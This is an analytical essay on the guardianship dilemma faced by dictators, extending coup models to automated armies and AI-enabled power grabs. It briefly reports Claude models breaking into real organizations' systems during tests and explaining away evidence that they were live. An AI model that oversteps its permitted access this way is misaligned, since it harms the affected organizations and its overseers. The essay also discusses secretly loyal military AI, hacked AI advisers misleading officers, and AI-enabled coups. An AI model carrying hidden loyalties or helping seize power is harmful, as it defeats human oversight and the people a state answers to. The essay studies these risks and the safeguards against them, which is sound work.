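The army Saddam needed against Iran could also have overthrown him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. The usual view is that a more dangerous enemy makes the dilemma worse, because the ruler has to build a stronger army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) object in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies.

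In their model, a general decides whether to attempt a coup, and then whoever is in power faces the enemy. Let p be the chance that the coup succeeds and q the chance that the army then defeats the enemy. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and a coup costs him c. He gets nothing if he loses to either opponent. Loyalty is then worth qb to him and a coup is worth pq − c, so he rebels if

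q(p − b) > c

The army's chance of winning each fight is its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. A strong enemy lowers the army's chance of beating it, which makes a coup less attractive.

The table applies the model to invented numbers. Ruling is worth 100, the general's present position is worth 30, and he loses 20 by staging a coup. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1.

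| Army's strength | Enemy's strength | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty | General's choice | Army's chance against the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 44 | 24 | Coup | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 10 | Loyalty | 33% |
| 1.6 | 1 | 17.9 | 18.5 | Loyalty | 62% |
| 1.6 | 8 | −10 | 5 | Loyalty | 17% |

A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always avoid a coup. He can safely build the larger army against a strong enemy, but against a weak one he has to keep his army small, which cuts its chance of winning from 80% to 62%.

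A ruler is in danger when his general knows more about the enemy than he does. If he builds the larger army and the enemy turns out to be weak, he will face a coup. If he builds the smaller one and the enemy turns out to be strong, his general stays loyal but will probably lose the war. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups result from uncertainty about threats rather than from the threats themselves.

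McMahon and Slantchev also reject the common claim that rulers do best with incompetent generals. In their model, a general with twice another's ability and half his resources is equally useful and equally dangerous, but costs less. A ruler should therefore hire the ablest general he can find and limit what he gives him. This assumes the ruler can judge a general's ability accurately. McMahon and Slantchev cite the fate of Saddam's senior officers after the war in support, but Talmadge's account of the Guard suggests that Saddam got rid of commanders who had proved their ability.

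Evidence on whether wars discourage coups is mixed. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises. But Sudduth's review describes a study by Bell and Sudduth that used global data from 1950 to 2011 and found that coup attempts were more likely during civil wars, especially when the rebels were strong. Those attempts were less likely to succeed. In Mali, for example, soldiers overthrew the president during a rebellion in March 2012. Officers may decide that the ruler is losing the war and that they will suffer for his defeat. The model leaves out this motive because in it the army's chance of beating the enemy doesn't depend on who is in power.

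### An army that stands aside

A general can also be disloyal by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers may let an uprising or rebellion bring down the ruler. If the general in the table expects a position worth 25 under the new government, then against the strong enemy he does better by standing aside than by staying loyal, which is worth 10, or staging a coup, which is worth 7.

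On this view, a competent army may not protect rulers when they need it, so they have less reason to want one even if it is unlikely to stage a coup. Paine expects such an army to fight for the ruler only against a radical movement that threatens everyone at the top, including the officers.

Weakening the army doesn't solve the problem either. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, Tunisia's president, kept his army small and poor and spent the money on the police. When mass protests broke out in January 2011, his officers had little to lose by abandoning him. In Libya, decades of coup-proofing left Gaddafi with an army that fought the 2011 rebels badly and defected in large numbers. Officers may stand aside because they have done badly under the current ruler or because they expect to do well under the next government.

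Rulers can make up for some of the fighting power they lose. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, by Brown, Fariss and McMahon, found in global data from 1970 to 2001 that rulers who had coup-proofed their armies tended to form alliances and to pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon may deter an invasion, but it doesn't help a ruler against a popular uprising. The effect of foreign support depends on the sponsor. *The Durability of Client Regimes* finds that Soviet sponsorship made a dictatorship less likely to collapse, while American, French and British sponsorship did not.

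Coup-proofing may also make rebellion more likely. In data on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000, Powell found that civil wars were more likely to begin where rulers had counterbalanced more. Philip Roessler found that African rulers who shut rival ethnic groups out of government faced fewer coups from them but more rebellions. A ruler might accept this trade-off because rebels usually start much further from the palace than his officers do.

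### Trust, skill, coordination and the will to shoot

A dictator wants officers who are trustworthy, skilled, able to coordinate large operations, and willing to fire on citizens on his orders. It is hard to find all of these qualities in the same people. Relatives may be trustworthy and willing to shoot, because they would fall with him, but he is unlikely to have enough relatives who can command a division. If he divides his forces and limits their training, he can rely less on any one commander's loyalty, but the forces coordinate badly. Professional officers have the skill and coordination to win a war, and could use both in a coup. They may also refuse to shoot protesters who might choose the next government.

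In 1986, Saddam used the expanded Republican Guard to fight Iran and the Special Republican Guard to protect himself from everyone else, including the Republican Guard troops who were winning the war.

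## Would automated security forces remove the trade-off between loyalty and competence?

A machine might fight as well as Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard without having any ambition to take power. If so, a ruler with automated soldiers and police would no longer have to choose between loyal forces and competent ones.

Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, made an early version of this argument in March 2016 on the politics blog Duck of Minerva. These weapons select and attack targets without a human operator. Most of the debate about them concerned war, but Roff expected authoritarian rulers to want them for use at home. A ruler has always had to give money, status or other goods to the people who carry out violence for him, and he would not have to reward weapons. If he linked them to systems that track people's movements and online activity, he could also intimidate the members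 of his ruling coalition instead of rewarding them.

One objection is that rulers need large institutions, whose staff want something in return. Roff replied that this was true of every regime so far, but that no regime had yet been able to use violence without relying on people. In the post, Roff offers no data and says little about who would build and maintain the weapons.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. The forces can overthrow the government, or let others do so, if it treats them too badly or harms the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole units or as individuals. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both restraints.

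The most detailed military argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. The report considers AI systems far more capable than today's, which could run robots that fully replace soldiers. Such systems could have singular loyalty, meaning they would put one person's orders above the law and institutions. That person could then stage a coup without persuading any soldiers to join.

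Forethought doesn't expect military AI to be loyal to one person by default, since many people would want it to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and he could use that to justify demanding that the AI obey him. It is also hard to specify what the AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and in a war scare a government may deploy it before settling that question. In a dictatorship, fewer people could insist that the AI follow the law, though the members of a junta would still have a strong reason to object if it obeyed only their chairman.

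### Which parts of the trade-off would go?

Automation would mostly move the problem of trust. An automated unit has no career or tribe, and nobody can bribe or shame it. It also lacks the fear of being purged that makes a human general readier to rebel. But somebody decides whose orders it accepts and may be able to change that later, so the ruler has to trust that person instead. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems don't form independent power bases "if successfully controlled", but that condition is hard to meet.

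*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because these states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which AI agents can only simulate, and because the agents may behave unpredictably or even act against the regime. A ruler may not care whether his guards feel anything as long as they obey, and human loyalty has often failed rulers too. But he would miss that loyalty if a usurper took the command codes, since machines that obey whoever holds the codes would change sides at once, while a devoted officer may fight the usurper.

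Automation could largely remove the conflict between loyalty and skill in combat roles, because software that flies a drone well doesn't attract followers as a successful general can. The ruler can also copy that software to all his other drones.

A dictator still has to find out whether the machines work. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports that the Uran-9, an unmanned combat vehicle Russia sent to Syria, struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away. Its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving, parts of its suspension were unreliable, and its remote control had a much shorter range than expected. The Russians learned of these faults, but engineers who fear punishment may tell a dictator that his robots are ready when they aren't, much as Iraqi officers hid defeats from Saddam.

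Automation could also make it safer for a ruler to let his forces coordinate, since machines can follow a common plan without officers training together or meeting. But a system that lets one person direct thousands of machines would do the same for anyone who took it over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the systems, and politicians among those who might try. It also notes that a cyberattack could disable an automated army or give the attacker control of it. Human armies are much harder to take over this way, since a plotter has to win over their officers.

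Automation would help a ruler most when human forces might refuse to fire. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, and various military commanders refused their orders. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. An automated force that simply followed instructions would not have refused.

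Engineers could, however, build automated forces that resist abuses. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, start from the My Lai massacre of 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians until a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed and confronted them. They ask whether a future drone could do what Thompson did. It might only pass on information, advise soldiers to stop, or threaten to shoot if they didn't. Its response would depend on choices made by its designers and commanders.

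A dictator would presumably choose obedience. He might also reverse the third design by using armed drones to threaten soldiers who refused to shoot. Probasco and Jang see signs that senior leaders in Russia and China may turn to technical systems to avoid relying on lower-level soldiers, though the reason they give is that those soldiers may lack training or good judgement.

An AI system may also fail to do what its owner intends. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told they were in a simulation. It found that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, but it found no attempt at concealment. An automated guard with similar faults might attack the ruler's own troops while trying to carry out his orders.

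### The people behind the machines

A ruler with an automated force would depend on the people who build, update, supply and repair it. There would be far fewer of them than soldiers in an army, and most would be unarmed. He could pay them well and watch them closely, but he might find a specialist harder to replace than a colonel.

The power of the people who keep a robot force running would depend on their work. If 3% of a ruler's working robots broke down each month and every repair technician went on strike, he would still have 97% of the force after one month, 69% after a year and just under half after two years. Soldiers can stop a crackdown on the day it happens, but a strike by technicians would probably leave him time to find replacements or force them back to work. Anyone who could change the software or switch it off might be able to stop the whole force at once.

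Many of these people would be outside the ruler's control. Roff expected governments that couldn't develop autonomous weapons to buy them, openly or on the black market. Even powerful states use commercial technology. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on American military networks, including classified ones. A foreign supplier could withhold parts and updates for its own reasons, just as a foreign protector can withdraw its troops.

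Suppliers can also disagree with a government about how it uses their products. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War drew Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. But companies often can't see what a government does with their systems, because their contracts may forbid them to keep data and much of the work is secret. A dictator could also threaten the staff of a domestic company, so he would have less to fear from that company than from a foreign one.

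The systems might also be secretly loyal to someone else, such as an executive at the company that made them. Forethought warns that a military might not be able to detect this if the supplier understood AI much better than anyone else who could check. If one supplier provided all the systems, a hidden loyalty or a security flaw could affect the entire force.

Automating the army could move the guardianship dilemma from a general to an engineer. In the earlier illustration, with an army of strength 4, personal guards of strength 1 and a weak enemy, a coup was worth 44 to the general and loyalty only 24. The same figures apply to an engineer who can take over the whole automated force and has the same interests as the general, so the ruler still faces a coup.

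### Would splitting control help?

Suppose the ruler buys half of his force from each of two suppliers, and each supplier's engineer can take over only the half that his company made. A rebel engineer then has a strength of 2, against a combined 3 for the other half and the guards. His chance of success falls from 80% to 40%. If he would command both halves after winning, a coup is worth 12 to him, so he stays loyal.

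But the general's coup cost him 20, partly because he had to recruit other people and might be caught. An engineer who could act alone might face a lower cost. If that cost were only 5, the coup would be worth 27, and he should rebel despite the second supplier.

Using two suppliers is a form of counterbalancing and has similar drawbacks. The two sets of machines may work together badly, and the arrangement gives little protection if both companies secretly rely on the same AI developer. It still appeals to a ruler because he can play the suppliers against each other while he alone commands both sets of machines.

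That leaves him as the only commander, so a plotter needs to capture only him or his means of giving orders. To limit the damage any one person can do, Forethought suggests putting groups of weapons under different officers, or requiring several people to approve important orders. It proposes these rules mainly to protect democracies, but a ruler who feared plotters might consider them too.

Suppose an order needs two electronic keys, and an enemy has an independent 5% chance of stealing each one in a given year. His chance of getting both is 0.25%, compared with 5% if one key is enough. But the second keyholder can refuse to approve an order, and might ask for something in return, so the ruler has a partner again. If the ruler keeps both keys himself, he avoids this but loses much of the protection against theft.

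Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. A ruler would probably want one in case his machines malfunctioned or changed sides, but anyone else with access to it could disarm him.

### How far had automation gone by late 2026?

Some autonomous weapons are old. A landmine, for example, explodes when somebody steps on it, without an operator. An expert quoted in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) says drones with AI are new because they can choose and attack targets nobody picked beforehand, and adapt to their surroundings.

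Such drones have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first such attack, about two years earlier near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian forces sent a swarm of ten drones into a chosen area, where AI identified the targets, and the drones killed at least two soldiers. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. It had no link to a human operator and steered using a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

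These drones could kill a general or frighten a crowd, but they could not arrest a minister, search a house or guard a prison. The July attack also shows how badly such a weapon can fail, even when its operators have chosen a simple type of target.

Elsewhere, AI mostly helped people fight. It was reportedly involved in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and it helped with targeting in the war against Iran. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes American military systems with increasing degrees of autonomy. The simplest combine data and look for patterns.

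Police have used robots for longer than they have used autonomous machines. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives, but officers controlled it remotely. To replace ordinary police, robots would need to climb stairs, handle people and tell a shopper from a rioter. Forethought cites a rough estimate from 2025 that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots would need significant technical progress before they could match people at every task.

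Legal limits were weak. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, while France wants a human to stay in the decision-making loop. Forethought notes that the American rules on autonomous weapons are only a department directive, which the government could withdraw at any time. In November 2026, countries met in Geneva to discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At the start of the meeting, Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. The meeting ended with a weaker agreement that left open whether future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

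Even binding rules might do little about repression at home, since the convention is about armed conflict and does not normally cover riots.

### A small automated guard

A ruler might benefit from automated forces long before he could automate his whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A small automated force might likewise be enough to seize or defend a capital.

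An automated force could still have human operators for some of its machines. A reader's comment under Roff's post on Duck of Minerva describes how this might work with riot-control robots. The ruler would need fewer operators than police officers, and digital records would let him supervise them closely. The operators would sit unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could control them. Because the operators would be in less danger than police on the street, the ruler could also use less deadly force against protesters and avoid creating martyrs.

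If each operator ran ten machines, 60 operators could do the work of a battalion of 600. A ruler may have 60 relatives he can trust, even if he doesn't have 600. If an operator refuses, somebody else can run his machines, whereas a soldier who defects can take his rifle with him.

An automated guard could also let the ruler keep the larger human army, which in the illustration was too dangerous to keep when the enemy was weak. Suppose the automated guard raises the strength of the ruler's protection from 1 to 4, the same as the larger army's. A coup's chance of success falls from 80% to 50%, and its value to the general falls from 44 to 20, below the 24 he gets from staying loyal. The ruler can then keep the larger army and its 80% chance of beating the enemy. Saddam tried something similar with his Special Republican Guard, but he had to trust the men in it. A ruler with an automated guard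 would still have to trust whoever controlled the software.

An automated guard would not make the army fight for the ruler. His generals could still stand aside during an uprising, and a force large enough to hold the palace may be far too small to hold the country. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on what sustains democracy, von Knebel (2026) concludes that partial or full military automation would help empower autocrats, but considers the automation of ordinary work and rising inequality larger threats.

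The ruler would also have to get the automated guard working before his officers stopped him. De Bruin found that creating even a human force can provoke a coup attempt, and officers who expected machines to replace them for good would have more reason to act early. While the guard was being tested, the officers would still command most of the troops.

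## Could AI let a leader skip the bargaining with allies?

Even a leader with an automated guard needs people to run ministries, command troops and deal with foreign governments, and those people can ask for something in return. In Forethought's report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a leader who took power with human help could eventually act entirely as they liked by "replacing all humans, including their closest allies, with loyal AI systems".

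AI has improved a great deal since the report came out in April 2025, but there is still no known case of a ruler who dropped a senior ally because AI could do the ally's job. So we can answer the question only as far as arguments, simple models and the history of dictators who had no AI allow.

The claim assumes that allies matter to a leader only for what they supply, that AI can supply it instead, and that the leader alone controls the AI.

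### What do allies supply?

Generals and ministers matter to a leader mostly because soldiers and officials obey them. AI could therefore make these allies dispensable by replacing the people under them, even if it didn't do the allies' own jobs. The table gives a rough judgement of how far this could go.

| What allies supply | What AI could take over | What would remain hard | How replaceable |
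|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Most desk work | Inspections, evictions, local disputes | Largely |
| Information | Searching records, following known people | Motives, and anything nobody wrote down | Largely |
| Money | Earning revenue without many workers | Building and guarding power plants and data centres | Partly, if AI comes to dominate the economy |
| Force | Flying drones, later running robots | Arrests, searches, guarding prisoners | Partly, until robots improve |
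| Legitimacy | Propaganda for the public | The backing of people whom other powerful people respect | Partly |
| Foreign ties | Translation, analysis, drafting | Persuading a foreign government to trust the regime | Least |

The order in which AI replaces people could matter as much as the final result. Rose Hadshar, one of the three Forethought researchers, agreed in a 2026 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that manual work might become more valuable for a time, because AI could replace office workers first. In a ruling coalition, that would weaken the planning minister before the police chief. Halfway through the change, a leader might depend more than ever on armed men, since he would have fewer powerful civilians to balance them.

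Hadshar compares AI with oil as a source of state revenue. She estimates that oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf monarchies and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. A government that relied on AI for revenue in the same way could ignore most taxpayers and would have little to fear from a strike. But even in Equatorial Guinea, which Hadshar describes as run for the personal wealth of the ruling family, the ruler has to share that wealth with relatives.

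Legitimacy is partly the ability to get people to cooperate. In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson describes a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually returned power because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people such rulers depend on. A respected general's endorsement would be harder to replace, because other officers learn something from his choice to support the leader that they could not learn from a machine built to praise him.

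Foreign suppliers may control access to the AI. Davidson considers whether AI companies could refuse to sell to countries at risk, or sell them only restricted systems. He worries that this would only cause a delay, because China could eventually sell powerful AI to any autocracy that wanted it. Until then, an ally whom a foreign supplier trusts has a relationship that the leader can't copy.

The assumption that the leader alone controls the AI is doubtful too. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI increases what a state can do but makes its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them, much as an automated army would depend on its engineers. Davidson expects a future army to use hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than identical robots with one brain, and says it might be very hard to make them all obey one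 master. He was talking about a company trying to do this in secret. A head of state could demand obedience openly, which should be easier, but he would still need contractors to make the systems obey him.

The assumption about what allies supply leaves out the harm they can do. A leader who no longer needs a general's division still has to take it away from him. AI could replace what an ally supplies long before it removed his ability to do harm, and in the meantime he would have little reason to stay loyal.

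### Who gets the AI?

The three-man game described earlier, in which X, Y and Z have powers of 3, 4 and 5, shows how much the outcome depends on who controls the AI systems. Normally all three stay in power, because if two of them expelled the third, the weaker of the two would be expelled next. The table applies this model to AI, which Acemoglu and his co-authors did not do. Its numbers are invented, and it treats AI as extra power for whoever controls it.

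| Who gains from AI | X | Y | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 4 | 5 | All three stay |
| Z, slightly | 3 | 4 | 6.5 | All three stay |
| Z, greatly | 3 | 4 | 8 | Z expels the others and rules alone |
| X, slightly | 4 | 4 | 5 | X and Y expel Z and share power |
| Y, slightly | 3 | 5 | 5 | Y and Z expel X and share power |
| X, greatly | 10 | 4 | 5 | X expels the others and rules alone |
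| All three equally | 13 | 14 | 15 | All three stay |

AI produces one-man rule in this game only if it makes one man stronger than the other two together. Z would need a power above 7. If AI instead raises the weakest man's power from 3 to 4, the strongest loses his place. If everyone gains the same amount, nobody can safely expel anyone, however powerful the AI systems are.

The person who gains the most power might be the minister who runs the government's data centres, rather than the chairman. His colleagues might have given him that job because it seemed dull. Stalin and Saddam Hussein both rose from posts that their colleagues had thought harmless.

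The game also shows how hard it could be to stop Z in time. While his power climbs from 5 towards 7, X and Y can still expel him together. But Y would then expel X, so X loses everything whether he helps or not. The fear of being expelled next normally protects all three men by discouraging any two from expelling the third, and here it protects Z while he gains power.

X and Y could get around this if Y first handed X some of his troops. With 3.5 each, they could expel Z by 7 to 5, and neither could then expel the other. The original game doesn't allow such transfers, and real commanders may find them hard to arrange. If they were easy, X and Y would have had a reason to make one before anybody had AI. Z's progress gives them a better reason, because they would now lose everything by waiting.

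### Would allies see it coming?

If a leader's allies expect him to discard them once he has machines to replace them, they may stop him from getting those machines. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised this possibility in an April 2025 interview with Davidson, suggesting that China's generals and the top thousand people in the Communist Party might oppose AI controls that let power pass to a handful of people. Davidson agreed, and said that today's wide distribution of power could survive automation if everyone knew whom the AI obeyed and what it would do if ordered to help seize power.

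Davidson was less hopeful about autocracies when he spoke to AXRP that August. He thought the leaders of countries such as China and Russia had already taken at least half the steps towards complete personal control, and said that preventing the rest sometimes felt hopeless. One of the few remedies he offered was that other powerful people in those countries might recognize the danger early and outmanoeuvre the leader.

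Allies could start by refusing to join him. Suppose a fourth man, who has AI, seeks partners among X, Y and Z, who have their original powers. Once his power passes 9, he is stronger than any two of them combined, so none of them can safely join him. Until it passes 12, the three together can still expel him. His AI therefore makes him a target between 9 and 12, and he would do better to hide his progress or get through that range quickly.

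Allies could also support the leader on condition that they share control of the AI systems, though a right to approve orders means little if he can replace the software. Forethought suggests computing a digital fingerprint of an AI model right after training and storing it in several safe places. Allies could adapt this by each keeping a copy of the fingerprint, which would let them test whether anyone had changed the model since.

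A fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty trained into the model beforehand. Forethought wants auditors looking for such loyalties to have access to the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. A general can't do this himself, so he would need experts who worked for him and not for the leader, and who could keep up with the supplier.

Allies who get neither a share of control nor a way out can strike first. In the earlier illustration of when a rebellion is worth the risk, a comfortable ally needed a 73% chance of success, and one who expected a purge needed only 50%. Suppose the chance of a successful coup falls steadily from 80% to 20% while the leader's automated forces enter service. Allies who expect him to discard them have half of that period to act. They have two years to find one another and agree on a plan if the change takes four years,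 but only two months if it takes four months. Allies who expect to keep their places have about five months even in the four-year case, because the chance soon drops below 73%.

AI systems that let a leader rule alone also give his allies a reason to seize them, at least while the systems would obey a new owner. If control of the systems doubles the value of winning from 10 to 20 in that illustration, allies who expect a purge should rebel whenever their chance of winning is above 37.5%. They would then have reason to rebel for almost three-quarters of the period instead of half.

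### When foresight fails

Faster change would favour the leader, because allies can't organise a conspiracy much faster than they can talk and build trust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the technological and political changes of the past century happening in a decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The comparison is meant to show that decisions get worse when technology speeds up and people don't. Allies with AI advisers could analyse their situation faster, but an officer would still need time to decide whether a colleague might betray him.

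Allies may also fail to notice what is happening. Hadshar was asked why the rich and powerful would let others take their influence. She said they might not be able to see who had the best models or the most computing power, or what deals others were making in private. They might mistake the start of a permanent loss of power for ordinary corruption. Wars, unemployment and other urgent problems could distract them. But she expects them to "fight tooth and nail" when the danger is obvious and nothing else seems more pressing.

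Members of a dictator's inner circle would probably see more than the business elites Hadshar had in mind, since they sit in meetings with the dictator. But the information they need is technical. Gaddafi's colleagues could count the officers he promoted from his tribe, but they might not have understood the significance of a change to the list of people whose commands a drone accepts.

A leader could use his allies' own AI tools to convince each of them that the others had already given in. Forethought describes a similar tactic in a coup scenario where most officers get strategic advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack it and have it tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support. Coup leaders have done something similar without computers. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which coup leaders gather the top commanders and announce that all of them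 have agreed. Nobody objects, and everyone takes the silence for consent.

Better AI might also help a leader decide whom to flatter, pay or remove, and in what order. Davidson expected AI to develop this ability later than coding or mathematics, because it is hard to train a system on political plans whose results depend on so many other people. The ability would help a leader most if his allies had nothing comparable. If each ally had an equally good AI adviser, they might all receive the same warning about him.

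Money can make allies less willing to act even when they understand the danger. Hadshar worries that AI will make people who own capital so rich that the most powerful can buy off anyone who might oppose them. Uzbekistan's clans accepted a similar bargain from President Karimov, but they could expect him to keep needing some of them. An ally who takes money from a leader with a fully automated state has no way to make that leader keep paying.

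In some countries, one person may command the military AI systems before anyone else objects. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that a head of state's demand for obedient military AI is arguably legal, so people who resisted it might themselves be staging a coup. An ally who waits for the leader to break the law before objecting could therefore act too late.

Allies who see the change coming should therefore be best able to protect themselves when it is slow and visible, and when several of them already command their own forces. Chile's navy and air force commanders could have refused to put their ships and planes under software that only Pinochet controlled, whereas the members of Saddam's council in August 1979 could not have refused him anything.

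### Could AI hold rulers to a deal?

AI might also help hold rulers to a promise to share power, which only the threat of a coup can enforce today. Hadshar suggests that AI systems might one day enforce deals permanently, though she says it isn't clear whether this will be technically possible. She was thinking of powerful states dividing resources, but the same idea could apply to the people at the top of one state.

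Suppose X, Y and Z, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, set up an automated guard that always defends whichever of them the others attack. The hardest attack to stop would be Y and Z against X, 9 against 3. A guard with a power of 7 would raise X's side to 10, enough to defeat that attack and every other. The three could then keep sharing power even if their own strengths changed somewhat, and they would have less need to watch one another.

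But if X, the weakest, took control of this guard, he would have a power of 10 against his colleagues' combined 9 and could rule alone. Y or Z could do the same. This is a new form of the guardianship dilemma, since any force that can protect the weakest member from the other two can also let him rule them. The deal would hold only if no member could reprogram the guard, build a second one in secret or cut off its electricity.

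The rulers would also have to tell the guard what counts as an attack. When the rest of Chile's junta declared General Leigh incapable of serving, though he was healthy, an automated guard would have had to decide whether to let him back into his office.

Forethought considers three ways for AI systems to handle ambiguous rules, and thinks each could be dangerous. They could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, which would give that person hidden power. They could predict how a committee would decide, but then the committee could use them to stage a coup. Or they could make their own judgement, but then somebody might exploit an unforeseen loophole. A guard that deferred to the majority of the junta would have helped to remove Leigh.

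An AI guard could more easily enforce rules that depend on facts it can check. It could refuse to obey a president whose term had expired, or release money only after every member of the ruling group had seen the accounts. It could do less to stop a leader from slowly gaining influence through promotions and favours, which the members might never have thought to forbid.

Hadshar also thinks AI could leave power with a small group, such as executives from several companies or the central committee of an international project that "calls the shots". If no member can use the AI systems without the others, they still have to bargain with each other, even though they no longer need anyone outside the group.

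### Would a smaller coup start closer to one-man rule?

AI could reduce the number of people needed to take power in the first place. This became a more practical concern in 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. Mythos could find and exploit software weaknesses by itself. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, a group including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase that used the model to repair important systems before attackers had anything similar.

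Some people argued that such a model could let a smaller group disrupt a government at a critical moment, because a few plotters might do work that once required a large team of skilled hackers. Others replied that repairs could keep pace if the companies running important systems got access first. That arrangement also let a private company decide who could defend themselves, which is another way for a small group to gain influence.

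Plotters who need fewer hackers to shut down a capital's communications still need the army to obey them, or at least stay in its barracks. Davidson thinks one person could win if 10% of a country's military AI were secretly loyal to him and the rest did nothing during a crisis. He would then start with very few partners to reward, and with no council of officers who could each claim to have put him in power.

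A head of state who uses AI to expand his own authority may not need fellow plotters. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats this kind of consolidation separately from a coup and describes it as probably more plausible. But such a leader starts with colleagues already in office, who may be harder to discard than a few conspirators because each has a post and a staff.

Having fewer partners doesn't always bring a leader closer to ruling alone. In the earlier game with four men, the strongest lost his place and the other three were secure. But going from three unequal partners to two always favours one man, because the stronger of the two can expel the other. If only Y and Z seize power, with strengths of 4 and 5, Z can expel Y at once.

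A small group may also find it easier to act together. Three officers can meet in one room and notice if one of them is cheating, while thirty may split into factions that a leader can handle separately. Chile's four-member junta restrained its leader longer than Libya's twelve-man council did. But each member of Chile's junta also commanded a whole service, so these two cases can't show how much the difference in size mattered. If AI reduced a seizure group to four people who each controlled an essential system, the leader might face harder bargaining than Gaddafi did. If the leader controlled all the systems and the other three were only advisers, he would be close to personal rule from the start.

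## What does one-person rule do to war, policy and growth?

A leader who no longer has to bargain with his colleagues can start a war or remake the economy without their consent. Studies comparing such leaders with juntas, ruling parties and elected governments have fairly consistent results on war and nuclear weapons, but their results on growth depend heavily on how they measure personal rule.

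### War and nuclear weapons

*Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) compared how often different kinds of dictatorship start military conflicts. Weeks expected this to depend on whether regime insiders can punish the leader for a bad decision, and on whether those insiders are soldiers or civilians, since officers tend to be more willing to use force. Civilian regimes in which senior party figures could restrain the leader were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Juntas and personalist leaders started more conflicts.

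The pattern doesn't prove that freeing a leader from his colleagues makes him aggressive. Weeks also argues that the struggle for sole power favours people willing to use force, and such a person might start wars under any system that let him. Soldiers may be more likely to take power in countries that already have hostile neighbours, which would make juntas look more aggressive than they are.

Nuclear weapons appeal to a ruler who fears both foreign armies and his own. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) points out that a nuclear programme gives military power to scientists, who can't stage a coup. A personalist ruler also has few colleagues who could object to the programme's cost or the foreign sanctions it might bring. North Korea kept paying for its programme in the 1990s while large numbers of its people starved.

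Way and Weeks tested the argument on data from 1946 to 2009, using two lists of nuclear programmes. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7% of years, compared with 2.1% for all other regimes. On the other, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%.

In their main tests, they adjusted for things a ruler can't easily change, such as the number of neighbouring countries, but deliberately not for how many conflicts a country had been in. If personal rule leads to conflict, and conflict makes a ruler want nuclear weapons, adjusting for conflicts would remove part of the effect they were looking for. In the version that also adjusted for wealth and military resources and left out the smallest economies, a personalist regime had about five times the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year on one list and six times on the other.

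These figures count years of effort, so a long programme adds more to them than a short one. Libya's, for example, lasted from 1970 to 2003 and never produced a weapon. When Way and Weeks looked only at when programmes began, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as other regimes to start one in a given year. The two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, so this estimate is much less certain. Way and Weeks (2014) reached the same overall conclusion in the published version of their article.

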